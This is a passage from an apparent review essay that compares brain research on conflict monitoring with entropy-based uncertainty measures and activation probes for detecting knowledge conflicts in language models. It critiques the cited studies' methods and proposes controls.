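Later results were mixed. Beldzik, Domagalik and colleagues (2015), in *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict*, applied Grinband's method to eye movements and found that conflict-related activity remained after they accounted for response time. Beldzik and Ullsperger then used the Stroop task and the Simon task, in which people respond to a dot's colour and ignore its position. The pre-supplementary motor area, which is next to the ACC, responded more on incongruent trials regardless of response time. Activity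 in the anterior midcingulate cortex, the region that Shenhav and colleagues mean by the ACC, seemed to reflect preparation for expected trials, possibly through learned associations. The brain may therefore have a conflict signal outside the region the 2001 theory proposed.

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so processing a single token takes no more steps when answers compete. The analogue would be a signal that grows as a reasoning model writes more tokens, even when the model is considering only one answer.

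### Which tests depend on the 2001 theory

Of the five tests for conflict monitoring, the competition test depends most on the 2001 theory. A signal that rose for every difficult question would fail this test, but could still resemble ACC activity if Brown and Braver were right. A signal that rose only with the length of the working-out would also fail, but would fit the time-on-task account.

The expected value account changes the control test. A system could detect strong conflict and leave its processing alone because the expected benefit was too small to justify an adjustment. Under the 2001 rule, this would count as a failure of control. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary the reward for a correct answer and see whether the system then adjusts.

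The reading test depends less on any one theory. The PRO model uses surprise to update later predictions, and in the expected value account, choosing a level of control requires signals about performance. A quantity that only a researcher's probe can extract would therefore fail the test under both, as it does under the 2001 theory. The time-on-task account doesn't require anything to read the signal. As for persistence, the updated predictions in the PRO model outlast the event that caused them, but they don't have to reduce later conflict.

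### Single neurons and brain damage

Much of this dispute rests on fMRI, which can reflect input from other regions as well as firing in the ACC. Recordings from individual neurons avoid that ambiguity. *The geometry of domain-general performance monitoring in the human medial frontal cortex* (2022) reports such recordings from people who performed two tasks with three kinds of conflict. Neurons that encoded conflict, errors and the probability of conflict were mixed together. Some encoded conflict after it had happened and helped update the estimate of how likely it was. More than one of the rival accounts may therefore describe part of what the region does.

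In the same recordings, the neurons' combined activity had some structure that carried over between tasks and some that was specific to each. The review *Cognitive Control* describes another experiment with electrodes inside the skull, in which researchers could decode conflict within each of three tasks but not from one task to another. It would be unreasonable to expect a language model's signals to generalize more fully than the brain's do.

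In monkeys, some of the evidence points away from the ACC. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* describes neurons that became active after the animal cancelled an eye movement it was preparing. Researchers found them in the supplementary eye field, another part of the medial frontal cortex, but not in the ACC. *Functional architecture of executive control and associated event-related potentials in macaques* later classified 75 neurons with this kind of activity as conflict monitoring neurons. In 71, the activity began too late to have helped stop the movement, though it could still have influenced later behaviour.

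A conflict signal may not require dedicated neurons. Yao and Vanduffel (2022), in *Neuronal congruency effects in macaque prefrontal cortex*, found that the activity of neurons that processed targets and distractors differed between congruent and incongruent trials. In *Conflict detection and resolution in macaque frontal eye fields* (2024), they found conflict effects about 100 milliseconds after the cue that caused the conflict. By analogy, a probe could detect conflict in a language model from the components that compute the answers, even if the model had no separate monitor.

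Brain damage gives a more direct test of whether behaviour depends on the ACC, but the results are inconsistent. In one study, conflict adaptation disappeared after surgeons removed tissue from the dorsal ACC. Boschin, Brkic and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict*, tested people on matching shapes by colour or form. Three patients with ACC damage showed no significant impairment in interference or adaptation, while three with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex no longer adapted. Three ACC patients are too few to rule out an effect, especially as their injuries didn't overlap, but monkeys with more precise lesions had shown the same pattern on this task.

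Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger group of 176 patients in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*. Stroop scores depended on left lateral frontal regions and not on the ACC. Their method could detect effects of ACC damage, since it found that the ACC contributed to another task, in which patients produced words beginning with S. But every word in their Stroop test was incongruent, and the score was the number of colours named in two minutes, so the test couldn't measure adjustment from one trial to the next. A patient without a working monitor might still have kept attention on the ink because the instructions never changed.

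Cipolotti and colleagues also reject the theory on conceptual grounds. They argue that whether two actions conflict depends on the goal, so a conflict detector would already need the knowledge that its signal is supposed to give the controller. The energy measure in the 2001 theory avoids part of this problem because it can indicate a likely error without information about which response is right.

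Cipolotti and colleagues' other argument uses language models, which produce complex behaviour although nothing in their design resembles a separate controller or conflict detector. They fairly conclude that such behaviour doesn't require one, but this doesn't establish what training has produced inside a particular model, and they did no experiments on language models. They accept that a system trained as a whole could adopt any internal organisation that works, although they would attribute control to the whole system.

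### Control or learned associations

The behavioural evidence also has a rival explanation, in which conflict adaptation might come from memory for particular stimuli and responses, with no change in attention. The repetition confound that Mayr, Awh and Laurey identified is one example. The *feature integration* account extends it to partial repetitions. It holds that people briefly bind the features of a stimulus to the response they made, and that the old binding interferes if only some of the features repeat.

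Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects*, explain why a larger set of stimuli can introduce a different problem. With four colours and random pairing, a word would match its ink on 25% of trials. Experimenters usually raise this to 50%, so "red" appears in red half the time and in each other colour only a sixth of the time. People can then learn to predict the response from the word. This *contingency learning* can also produce a pattern that looks like conflict adaptation, and some experiments found no adaptation once words no longer predicted responses.

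Blais and colleagues addressed a related finding that the 2001 Stroop model couldn't explain. Larry Jacoby and others had mixed color words that usually matched their ink color with color words that usually didn't. The word and ink matched on half of all trials, but interference was larger for the words that usually matched. People couldn't prepare for each kind of word because they didn't know which would appear next.

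Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, compared two versions of the model on 1,000 simulated lists. When conflict adjusted attention to all colours together, as in the 2001 theory, interference was 164.2 processing cycles for words that usually matched their colour and 163.5 for the others. When conflict adjusted only the connection for the colour just shown, interference was 191.5 and 161.3 cycles, which reproduced the human effect. The second version also showed more interference in lists where most words matched their colour, an effect that had seemed to require control over the whole task.

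This is still conflict monitoring, since the same measure sets the strength of control and only the target of control has changed. But control over single items makes the theory harder to separate from learned associations. It also can't explain conflict adaptation by itself, because the item-level model lost that effect in simulations when stimuli didn't repeat, whereas people can still show it. Blais and colleagues therefore suggested a model with both kinds of control.

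Better experiments have removed both repetitions and predictive pairings. Duthoo and colleagues describe a Stroop task with six colours, a flanker task with six letters, and a task with 120 unique combinations of pictures and words. Conflict adaptation remained in all three. Other researchers also found it when they alternated between separate sets of stimuli and responses, so that nothing could repeat from one trial to the next. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks* (Questienne, van Dijck and Gevers, 2021) describes a consensus that both associations and control contribute to the effect.

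The same confounds could arise if researchers gave a language model a series of Stroop items in one prompt. The model can attend to every earlier item, so it could copy a repeated answer or learn from the prompt that a particular word usually appears in a particular colour. Either could reduce interference even if the model computes no measure of conflict.

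## Entropy and other uncertainty measures compared with conflict

A language model's output probabilities are the easiest place to look for a sign that two answers are competing. Software can measure how widely they are spread at every token with very little computation, and developers already use this measure to flag answers that may be wrong. However, probability can be spread out for reasons unrelated to two rival answers, so a wide spread alone doesn't show conflict.

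### Four ways to measure spread

*Token entropy* applies Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty to the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, one bit if two tokens have half each, and two bits if four tokens have a quarter each. In the invented case where Lyon had a probability of 73% and Paris 27%, the entropy is 0.84 bits.

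The *margin* is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, p₁ − p₂. A small margin means the two tokens are almost equally likely. For Lyon and Paris, the margin is 0.46.

*Varentropy* measures how unevenly the uncertainty is distributed. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, which is high for improbable tokens, and entropy is the average surprisal. Varentropy is the variance around that average:

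V = Σ pᵢ (−log₂ pᵢ − H)²

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) describes varentropy as high where the uncertainty is concentrated on a few alternatives. This doesn't hold for an exact tie. If two tokens each have half the probability, they are equally surprising, so varentropy is zero, as it is when one token is certain.

All three measures treat a difference in wording as a difference in output. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens, so a model that always gives the same answer can still have high entropy at the first token. Farquhar and colleagues developed *semantic entropy* to avoid this problem. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe the calculation in three steps. Software samples several answers to the same question, typically between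 five and ten. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The software then computes entropy over the groups, where qₖ is the share of the samples in group k:

H(semantic) = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example from Qwen 0.5B, a very small model. Five samples on one multiple-choice question produced the answers D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, so

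H(semantic) = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.529 + 1.393 = 1.922 bits

Five identical answers would give zero, and five different ones 2.32 bits.

With so few samples, semantic entropy can miss a fairly likely competing answer. If Lyon has a probability of 73% and Paris 27%, all five samples will be Lyon about 21% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero.

### Berlyne's criteria for a measure of conflict

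Botvinick and colleagues list three criteria for a measure of conflict, taken from Berlyne's work of the 1950s. The measure should rise with the absolute activation of the competing representations and with their number, and it should be highest when their activations are equal.

Entropy rises with the number of competitors and peaks when they are equal. But it depends only on proportions, so it doesn't change if every activation doubles. The review *Information Theory and Cognition* likewise notes that entropy meets most of Berlyne's requirements but not all of them. His own measure multiplies entropy by the average activation:

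conflict = H × average activation

Researchers must convert activations into proportions before computing entropy, for example by dividing each activation by the total. Hopfield energy, the product of the competing activations, doesn't require that step. The table compares the three measures on pairs of responses, using a weight of −1 between the two responses to calculate energy.

| Activations | Energy | Entropy (bits) | Berlyne's measure |
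|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Energy is 0.09 both when two responses are each at 0.3 and when one is at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, objects that these situations are very different, because neither response leads in the first and one is far ahead in the second. Nozari defends a conflict-based account of how speakers detect their own errors, but argues that energy is a poor measure for testing such accounts in some networks.

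The example is weaker evidence against energy than it appears, because the pairs also differ in total activation, which is 0.6 for the equal pair and 1.0 for the unequal one. Berlyne held that conflict should increase with both absolute activation, which is higher in the unequal pair, and equality, which is higher in the equal pair, but he left open how to weigh them. If the total stays at 1.0, energy increases with equality as he required, from 0.09 for activations of 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.25 for two activations of 0.5. Berlyne's measure puts Nozari's two pairs in the more intuitive order, but it also produces ties. For example, two activations of about 0.23 score the same as 0.1 and 0.9.

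Nozari treats conflict as the closeness of the responses' activations, because an error is more likely when no response is clearly ahead. This is sensible for predicting errors, but it ignores how strongly the responses are activated. Entropy has the same limitation, since it is 1 bit for two equally active responses whether both are weak or both are strong. Energy and Berlyne's measure are better suited to the competition test because they rise with support for the competing responses.

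### Strong and weak rivals can have the same probabilities

In a language model, the softmax step discards absolute strength when it turns logits into probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two tokens with logits of 20 and 18, and two others with logits of 30 and 28. Both pairs have probabilities of 88% and 12%.

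A logit can be interpreted as evidence built up during training. Suppose a model saw one question three times in training, with a different answer each time, and another question 3,000 times, with the answers split among three. The model has far more evidence about the second question, but the probabilities could be the same for both.

The same thing can happen in a knowledge conflict. If the passage and the stored fact in the Lyon example both had a stronger effect and raised the two cities' logits by 6 each, the probabilities would barely change, because the other tokens already had almost no probability. Entropy would stay at 0.84 bits even though both answers had more support.

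Computing energy from the outputs doesn't solve this. If the activations in the formula are probabilities, the products over all pairs of tokens add up to (1 − Σpᵢ²)/2, which is another measure of spread. Logits don't work either, because a logit of zero has no special meaning, whereas an activation of zero in Botvinick and colleagues' networks means that a response is inactive. Subtracting 19 from every logit doesn't change the model's behavior, but it turns logits of 20 and 18, whose product is 360, into 1 and −1, whose product is −1.

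Ma, Chen and colleagues argue that training constrains the overall level of the logits. They rewrite the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) as a term for classifying correctly plus terms that penalise large logits. This doesn't establish their claim, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the total loss unchanged. The classification term cancels any change in the penalty terms. The level of the logits may still reflect how much a model learned about a subject, but only experiments can show that it does.

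Distributions with different shapes can also have the same entropy. Two tokens with 50% each give 1 bit, but so does one token with 90% and 40 others with 0.25% each, to within rounding, even though the top token has no close rival. The margin between the top two probabilities separates these cases, since it is zero in the first and almost 0.90 in the second. Varentropy also separates them, with values of zero and about 6.5. But a margin of zero doesn't guarantee two strong rivals, because 100 tokens with 1% each also have a margin of zero.

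A researcher can therefore use entropy and the margin together to find places where two tokens share most of the probability, but can't tell from these measures whether the two tokens belong to incompatible answers.

### Ignorance, wording and rivalry

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines *epistemic* uncertainty as a lack of knowledge and *aleatoric* uncertainty as variability in the task itself, such as an ambiguous question or several correct phrasings.

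A knowledge conflict doesn't fit either definition well. A model with Lyon in its prompt and Paris in its weights doesn't lack an answer, and the question isn't ambiguous in the ordinary sense. Researchers also classify conflicts differently. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes conflicting inputs under aleatoric uncertainty, while *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) treats competition between two contradictory prices as epistemic. For the competition test, it is more useful to separate ignorance, variation in wording, and competition between answers.

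Ignorance can produce high entropy with very little competition. Suppose a question about an obscure country weakly activates 20 cities, each at 0.01. Their entropy is 4.3 bits, far more than two strongly activated answers could produce, but their energy is only 0.019.

Variation in wording can produce high entropy even when the answer is settled. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes a response in which the model began a phrase with "At". The word had a probability of only 0.252, probably because the phrase could have begun in many other ways rather than because the reasoning was uncertain.

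A question can also have several correct answers. When Ma, Chen and colleagues asked Llama 2 for the name of a president, the most likely first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377. The model was much more confident in its answer to a question about the future of the universe, which physicists haven't settled. They attribute this to the model having learned the names of many presidents but only one hypothesis about the universe.

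Whether "Barack" and "Abraham" are in conflict depends on what "incompatible" means. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* criticises Botvinick and colleagues for leaving the term ambiguous, since it could mean only logically contradictory responses or any responses that differ. Their simulation of stem completion suggests the broader reading, because FISH and FIND are both acceptable but still compete. On that reading, "Barack" and "Abraham" also compete, as do "At" and "In", because a model can output only one token at a time.

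The broad reading makes token entropy look more like a measure of conflict, but conflict between words rather than answers. A signal that rose whenever several phrasings were possible would be a poor guide to whether a passage contradicts a fact the model has stored.

### Adding strength or contradiction to the measure

Ma, Chen and colleagues try to separate ignorance from the other cases by using the logits directly. They take the K tokens with the highest logits, z₁ to z_K, and define

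epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ(zₖ + 1)

For logits of 20 and 18, the score is 2/40, or 0.05. For 30 and 28, it is 2/60, or about 0.033, so the two pairs no longer look the same. The method combines this score with a measure of how evenly the logits are distributed.

If the logits are low and even, the model probably lacks knowledge, as when Llama 2 recommended chromium to diabetes patients. If one token is well ahead but the logits are generally low, the model may be repeating something it knows little about, such as a medicine it named earlier in its answer. The token's high probability would make it look reliable.

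Logits that are high and even come closest to rivalry, since several tokens have strong support. But the example given is a comma that many other words could have replaced. The method accounts for how strong the support is but doesn't check whether the candidates are incompatible.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to models whose logits are not public. The method trains a second model to reproduce the first one's responses, then uses the second model's logits. An uncertainty score from those logits might predict errors, but it can't be direct evidence of competition inside the original model.

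Dentan and colleagues instead adjust entropy according to whether the candidate tokens contradict each other. In one of their examples, a model wrongly gives a product's price as $1,699. After "$1,", the tokens "699" and "499" would complete contradictory prices. After the price, the choice between "an" and "the" doesn't affect the facts.

To detect contradictions cheaply, they counted which tokens appear directly before and after each candidate in Wikipedia. "699" and "499" have similar neighbours because either can fill the same place in a sentence, so the method treats them as contradictory. "An" and "the" have different neighbours. The software combines these scores with the token probabilities in a matrix, and computes entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues, λᵢ:

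score = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

If every candidate contradicts every other, the eigenvalues are the candidates' probabilities and the score equals ordinary token entropy. If no candidates contradict each other, the score is close to zero, however evenly the model spreads its probability. A high score therefore requires both a spread of probability and contradiction between the candidates.

This is close to what the competition test requires, but the Wikipedia counts don't depend on the question. "Barack" and "Abraham" may well have similar neighbours, and the method would then treat them as contradictory even if the user had asked for any president. The calculation also starts from probabilities, so it can't distinguish strong rivals from weak ones any better than entropy can.

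### How well the measures predict errors

Most studies judge an uncertainty measure by how well it predicts wrong answers. A common score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50%.

Semantic entropy has an obvious weakness here. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, semantic entropy is zero. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. They propose a replacement, *semantic energy*, which also groups the sampled answers by meaning but then uses logits in place of probabilities. For a group of answers from n samples,

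semantic energy = −(1/n) × Σ (average logit of the tokens in each answer)

The sum covers the answers in the group. A lower value means higher logits and, they argue, a more reliable answer.

The comparison of semantic energy with semantic entropy used two models, Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, and two sets of factual questions, one in Chinese and one in English. The AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 69.6% to 77.4%, and that of semantic energy from 74.8% to 81.0%. When all the samples agreed, semantic entropy was no better than guessing because it was always zero. The AUROC of semantic energy in those cases was 58.9% to 66.7%, only modestly better than chance.

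Despite the shared name, semantic energy does not measure conflict the way Hopfield energy does. It is based on an analogy with physics, in which low energy means stability. Its formula uses the logits of the tokens that the model printed and has no term for a competing answer, so a weakly supported answer would score as highly uncertain even if it had no competitor. Its advantage was also largest where the samples agreed. It most likely detects the model's unfamiliarity with the subject, although samples can agree even when there is a competing answer that the model never printed.

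Dentan and colleagues looked for false claims within longer responses, using 16 models and four European languages. They compared their method with CCP, an established method that uses a separate language model to judge contradiction. CCP did slightly better overall, but the new method's most confident warnings were more accurate. Until each method had found a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78% of the claims flagged by the new method were false, compared with 69% for CCP.

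This is some evidence that contradiction between candidate tokens carries useful information. It doesn't show that the method would detect a knowledge conflict, because Dentan and colleagues studied factually wrong claims and excluded claims that contradicted the prompt.

Mudgal tested very small models and found that average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, whether or not the answers were right. Semantic entropy varied more. In the example with the answers D, A, B, D and C, it was high enough for the software to pass the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

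These two findings are hard to reconcile. Mudgal reports that the small models gave each token a probability above 99.9%, but five samples from such a distribution should almost always be identical. The study may have recorded or computed the probabilities in a way that understated token entropy, so the result is weak evidence that token entropy fails in small models.

The gains from semantic entropy are also difficult to interpret. In 13 of the 35 combinations, passing questions to the larger model gave the best accuracy of the methods tested, but each combination had only 20 to 50 questions. A larger model can improve accuracy even on randomly chosen questions, and Mudgal's seven methods didn't include random selection. With Gemma3-1B, which gave consistent but incorrect answers, semantic entropy stayed near zero and the method didn't help.

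Ambiguous questions can make a model's measured uncertainty misleadingly high or low. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that questions with several valid answers raised the uncertainty of correct responses, which made those responses harder to tell apart from errors. When a question was underspecified, models could settle on one interpretation and answer consistently, so uncertainty stayed low. Asking the model to state its uncertainty in words worked better for some models.

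*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* cites a 2025 proof that some common measures are guaranteed to track a lack of knowledge only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. The same work found that the measures' performance fell almost to chance on ambiguous questions.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating uncertainty from a question's possible interpretations, without generating answers. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?" could refer to any of several sports. A model's answers could vary because they refer to different sports or because the model lacks the correct answer. The method avoids confusing these two causes, but several plausible interpretations of a question are not evidence that the model activated them together.

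### Whether any of them passes the competition test

A measure can predict errors accurately without tracking competition, because ignorance also causes errors. A score that rises whenever a model is likely to be wrong would resemble Brown and Braver's error-likelihood signal more than conflict. To separate the two, researchers could compare two sets of questions that a model gets wrong equally often. One set would ask about facts the model has learned, with a false passage about each fact in the prompt, and the other would ask about facts it never learned. A measure of competition should be higher for the first set, provided that the stored answer is active too.

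Without results of that kind, the case against these measures rests mainly on their definitions. Token entropy fails the competition test because weak guesses and harmless choices of wording can raise it as much as two strong answers do. Semantic entropy removes much of the effect of wording, but it is still high when a model's guesses vary between Naples, Rome and Berlin. Semantic energy has no term that measures competition between answers.

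Dentan and colleagues' score comes closest to measuring conflict, since it rises only when likely tokens also appear to contradict each other. A true measure of conflict would also have to judge contradiction in the context of the question and rise with the strength of support for each answer. Researchers can't get that strength from output probabilities, so they have to look for it in the activations.

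## Probes for conflict between context and stored knowledge

Researchers usually look for knowledge conflicts in a model's activations by training a probe to predict whether a passage in the prompt agrees with or contradicts the answer the model gives from memory. An accurate probe shows that the activations differ between the two cases, but something other than conflict could cause the difference.

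### Training a probe to detect conflict

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind that others have since reproduced. Their main results are for Llama3-8B, an open 32-layer model from Meta.

The researchers first asked the model each question without a passage and treated its answer as its parametric knowledge. Three examples in the prompt showed the expected answer format. The model always output its most likely next token, so its answer didn't depend on random sampling.

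They then paired each question with two passages, one that supported the recorded answer and one that supported a different answer. The main results use NQSwap, a dataset of 4,746 such pairs. Its altered passages replace one name with another and keep the surrounding text, like an article about France with "Paris" changed to "Lyon".

The model processed each passage together with its question, and they recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. The probe therefore makes its judgement before the model has answered. At each layer, they trained a separate logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes

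P(conflict) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the activation vector and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. For example, if h were (2, −1) and w were (1.5, 1), the sum would be 2 and the probability of conflict would be about 88%.

Training adjusts the weights so that the probability is high for contradicting passages and low for agreeing ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the probe only on questions it hadn't seen in training, and repeated training 20 times from different random starting points.

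The probe did no better than chance in the early layers. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14, and then fell slightly. After layer 14, probes trained on what the attention heads and the MLP each add to the residual stream were much less accurate than the probe on the stream itself, which suggests that the later layers add little new information about the conflict. Llama2-7B, an older model, showed a similar rise and fall on three datasets.

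If two prompts put different passages before the same question, the residual stream at the last position starts out the same in both. It can differ only after attention has brought in information from the passage, whether about a conflict or merely about an odd word. A probe could therefore be at chance in the early layers and still rely on the passage's wording in later ones.

A second probe predicted which source the model would follow. Zhao and colleagues used only the contradicting passages for this probe and grouped them by whether the model gave the passage's answer or its own. The probe was most accurate at layer 16, or around layer 17 in their additional tests. They conclude that the model chooses a source after detecting the conflict.

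The order of the two peaks is weak evidence for that conclusion. The peaks are only two or three layers apart, and the second probe's accuracy improves gradually from the first layer up to its peak. The network could also compute both kinds of information independently, with one taking a few more layers to reach a form that a linear probe can use.

Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, repeated the conflict experiment with the same model and dataset. Their probe peaked at about 80% at layer 13, matching the location of the original peak more closely than its height. The difference in height could come from the training settings, since the penalty they report for large weights is twice the original one, but they didn't test this.

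### Altered text or disagreement with memory

The two classes in these experiments contain different passages, so a probe could succeed by detecting altered text. Suppose an edit replaces "Paris" with "Lyon", so that an article says Lyon, on the banks of the Seine, is the capital of France. The model could register the mismatch between Lyon and the Seine even if "Paris" never became active as an answer to the question. Zhao and colleagues don't report a control for this.

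Their second probe avoids part of the problem because all its prompts contain altered passages. However, it predicts which answer the model will give, and a model can follow one source without any close competition between the two. The two groups of prompts may also differ in other ways. For example, the model may rely on memory more often for questions about famous people.

The reproduction gives another reason for suspicion. Laraspata and colleagues list all 4,746 pairs in the dataset, and the model is unlikely to have stored every answer. If they kept the questions it couldn't answer, even a perfect detector of disagreement with memory would have made many errors. If the model had stored half the answers, for example, the detector would correctly label all the prompts about those but only half of the rest, because the model's memory would give no basis for telling the two versions of the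 passage apart. Its accuracy would be 75%, below the probe's 80%. The one-half share is invented, but anyone with the model could measure the real one.

The same check would provide a simple control. Researchers could train the probe on questions that the model can answer from memory, then test it on questions that it can't, using original and altered passages in both cases. If the probe labelled 90% of altered passages as conflicts when the model knew the fact and 85% when it didn't, most of its success would come from the text.

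This control also has a weakness, since the facts a model has learned tend to be about better-known subjects. A stronger control would keep the passage the same and change what the model has learned.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, did this for a different kind of conflict, between two facts that are both in the model's weights. They created short biographies of fictional people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university the person attended. They trained one copy of a model on both versions and another copy on only one. They then gave both copies the same prompt, for example "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", so the prompt can't explain any difference between the copies.

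They used the logit lens to compute entropy over the possible next tokens at each layer. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at the same rate in both copies until layer 40. It then kept falling towards zero in the copy that had learned one university, but rose towards 1 in the copy that had learned two. If the entropy is in bits, 1 is the value for two equally likely answers. Three other models showed the same pattern.

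Token entropy is better evidence of conflict here than in most of its uses, because the design removes the other likely causes of high entropy. Ignorance can't explain the rise, because both copies had learned an answer, and neither can differences in prompt wording. The rise starting in late layers is less informative, because the logit lens can miss competition in earlier ones.

Researchers could adapt this method to conflicts between context and memory. They would train one copy of a model on the claim that Niels Cavalli attended university X, a second on the claim that he attended university Y, and a third on neither. Each copy would then receive both passages.

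| What the copy learned | Passage names X | Passage names Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | agreement | conflict |
| Y | conflict | agreement |
| neither | no stored answer | no stored answer |

In the first two rows, each passage produces a conflict in one copy and agreement in the other, so neither the passage nor the copy alone predicts the label. A linear probe that only added these two clues could get at most three of the four combinations right. The third row checks for false alarms, since the score should stay low for both passages when the model has learned neither answer.

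The copies' activations probably remain comparable after training, since Pham and colleagues could often change one copy's answer by moving activations into it from the other. If training changed the copies too much, a single probe couldn't work on both.

### From questions to computer code

A probe that detects altered articles shouldn't work on a task with a completely different kind of text. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) trained probes on questions about capital cities and Olympic gold medallists, then tested them on programming. They used three Llama 3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

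To create a conflict in programming, the researchers first asked the model to solve a problem in Python and identified the functions and operators in its solution. They then gave it the same problem with a statement that Python had removed one of those functions or operators. This statement conflicts with the model's training, which favours using the removed item.

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of task exceeded 97% accuracy on factual questions in the last layer of all three models, and on code from layer 5 onwards. The factual result is less impressive than it appears because about two thirds of the prompts contained a conflicting statement, so a probe that always answered "conflict" would have scored about 67%. The probes scored roughly that in the first layer. The code result is also less impressive than it appears, because near-perfect accuracy in such early layers probably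 reflects the wording of the prompts.

Bae and colleagues also leave unclear which label the probes learned. They describe the probes as predicting whether the model's answer relies on memory or on the prompt, but they list the data as conflicting and true statements. Either label would leave an easy shortcut. If the label was the answer's source, a probe could predict it quite well by recognising the topic. Given a plain false statement, the 8-billion-parameter model gave its stored answer to 99% of the questions about capitals, but accepted the prompt's answer to 77% of the Olympic questions. If the label was the type of statement, the probe could have used the difference in text.

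The transfer test is more informative because recognising a false statement about Olympic medallists does not directly help with Python. In most layers, the probes scored close to 50% on code, which is chance level because the two classes were the same size. But in the largest model, accuracy reached 80.65% at layer 20 and 72.66% at layer 21, then fell back to 50% at layer 22.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe at layer 23 was only 28.41% accurate on the code prompts, well below chance. Reversing its answers would have given almost 72%, which means that the probe had found a difference that also existed in the code prompts but usually labelled them the wrong way round. The meaning of a true conflict signal shouldn't reverse when the task changes, so the probe may have used some other property that happened to accompany conflict in the factual questions.

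A probe can also transfer successfully and still have an accuracy of 50%. In many layers, the average accuracy was exactly 50.00%, which suggests that the probe gave every code prompt the same label. This could happen even if all the conflicting prompts received higher scores than the non-conflicting ones, if the cut-off learned from factual questions was wrong for code. AUROC would show whether the scores separated the two kinds of prompt, because it compares them without using a cut-off.

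Bae and colleagues conclude that the models don't have a strong, general and linear representation of conflict, but that one may begin to appear as models grow. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. The second is based on only three model sizes, and the strongest evidence for it comes from the best few of the largest model's 32 layers. With a more flexible, nonlinear probe, the smallest model had the highest transfer accuracy, at 74%. The nonlinear probe was at chance in layer 20 of the largest model, where the linear probe had done best.

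### From false passages to false answers

Laraspata and colleagues tested another kind of transfer by applying the probes they had trained on altered passages to answers that other models had written, some of them false. They gave Llama-3-8B the questions together with these answers and checked whether the probes separated the false answers from the true ones. If Llama-3-8B has stored the right answer, a false one should conflict with it.

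The AUROC was close to 50%, the score for random guessing. Accuracy was higher in a few layers but declined between about layers 15 and 25, where the same probes had detected altered passages well. In the reverse test, on another model, Falcon-7B, a probe trained on output logits to detect false answers had an AUROC of 65.5% on that task but only 51.7% on conflicting passages.

They conclude that models represent false answers and knowledge conflicts differently. But the conflict probe may have learned something specific to the altered passages rather than disagreement with stored knowledge. Llama-3-8B also may not have stored many of the correct answers. Testing it on the same questions without the supplied answers would show how often a conflict was possible.

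They also report that the conflict probe's accuracy was stable across 14 languages, and take this as a sign of robustness. But every answer in that dataset was false, so a probe that labelled all prompts as conflicts would have scored 100% in every language. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe could tell true answers from false ones.

### Token-by-token detection in long reasoning

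The experiments described so far examine the model only just before or as it begins its answer. When a model writes out long reasoning, a conflict could become active at only some steps. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these steps in three models that accept images as well as text.

Vision-language models have three sources of information: the image, the prompt and their training. In one study, researchers created inputs that put two of these sources in conflict. Some used computer-generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand. Others paired an ordinary photograph with a false description, or listed popular misconceptions and asked whether they explained something.

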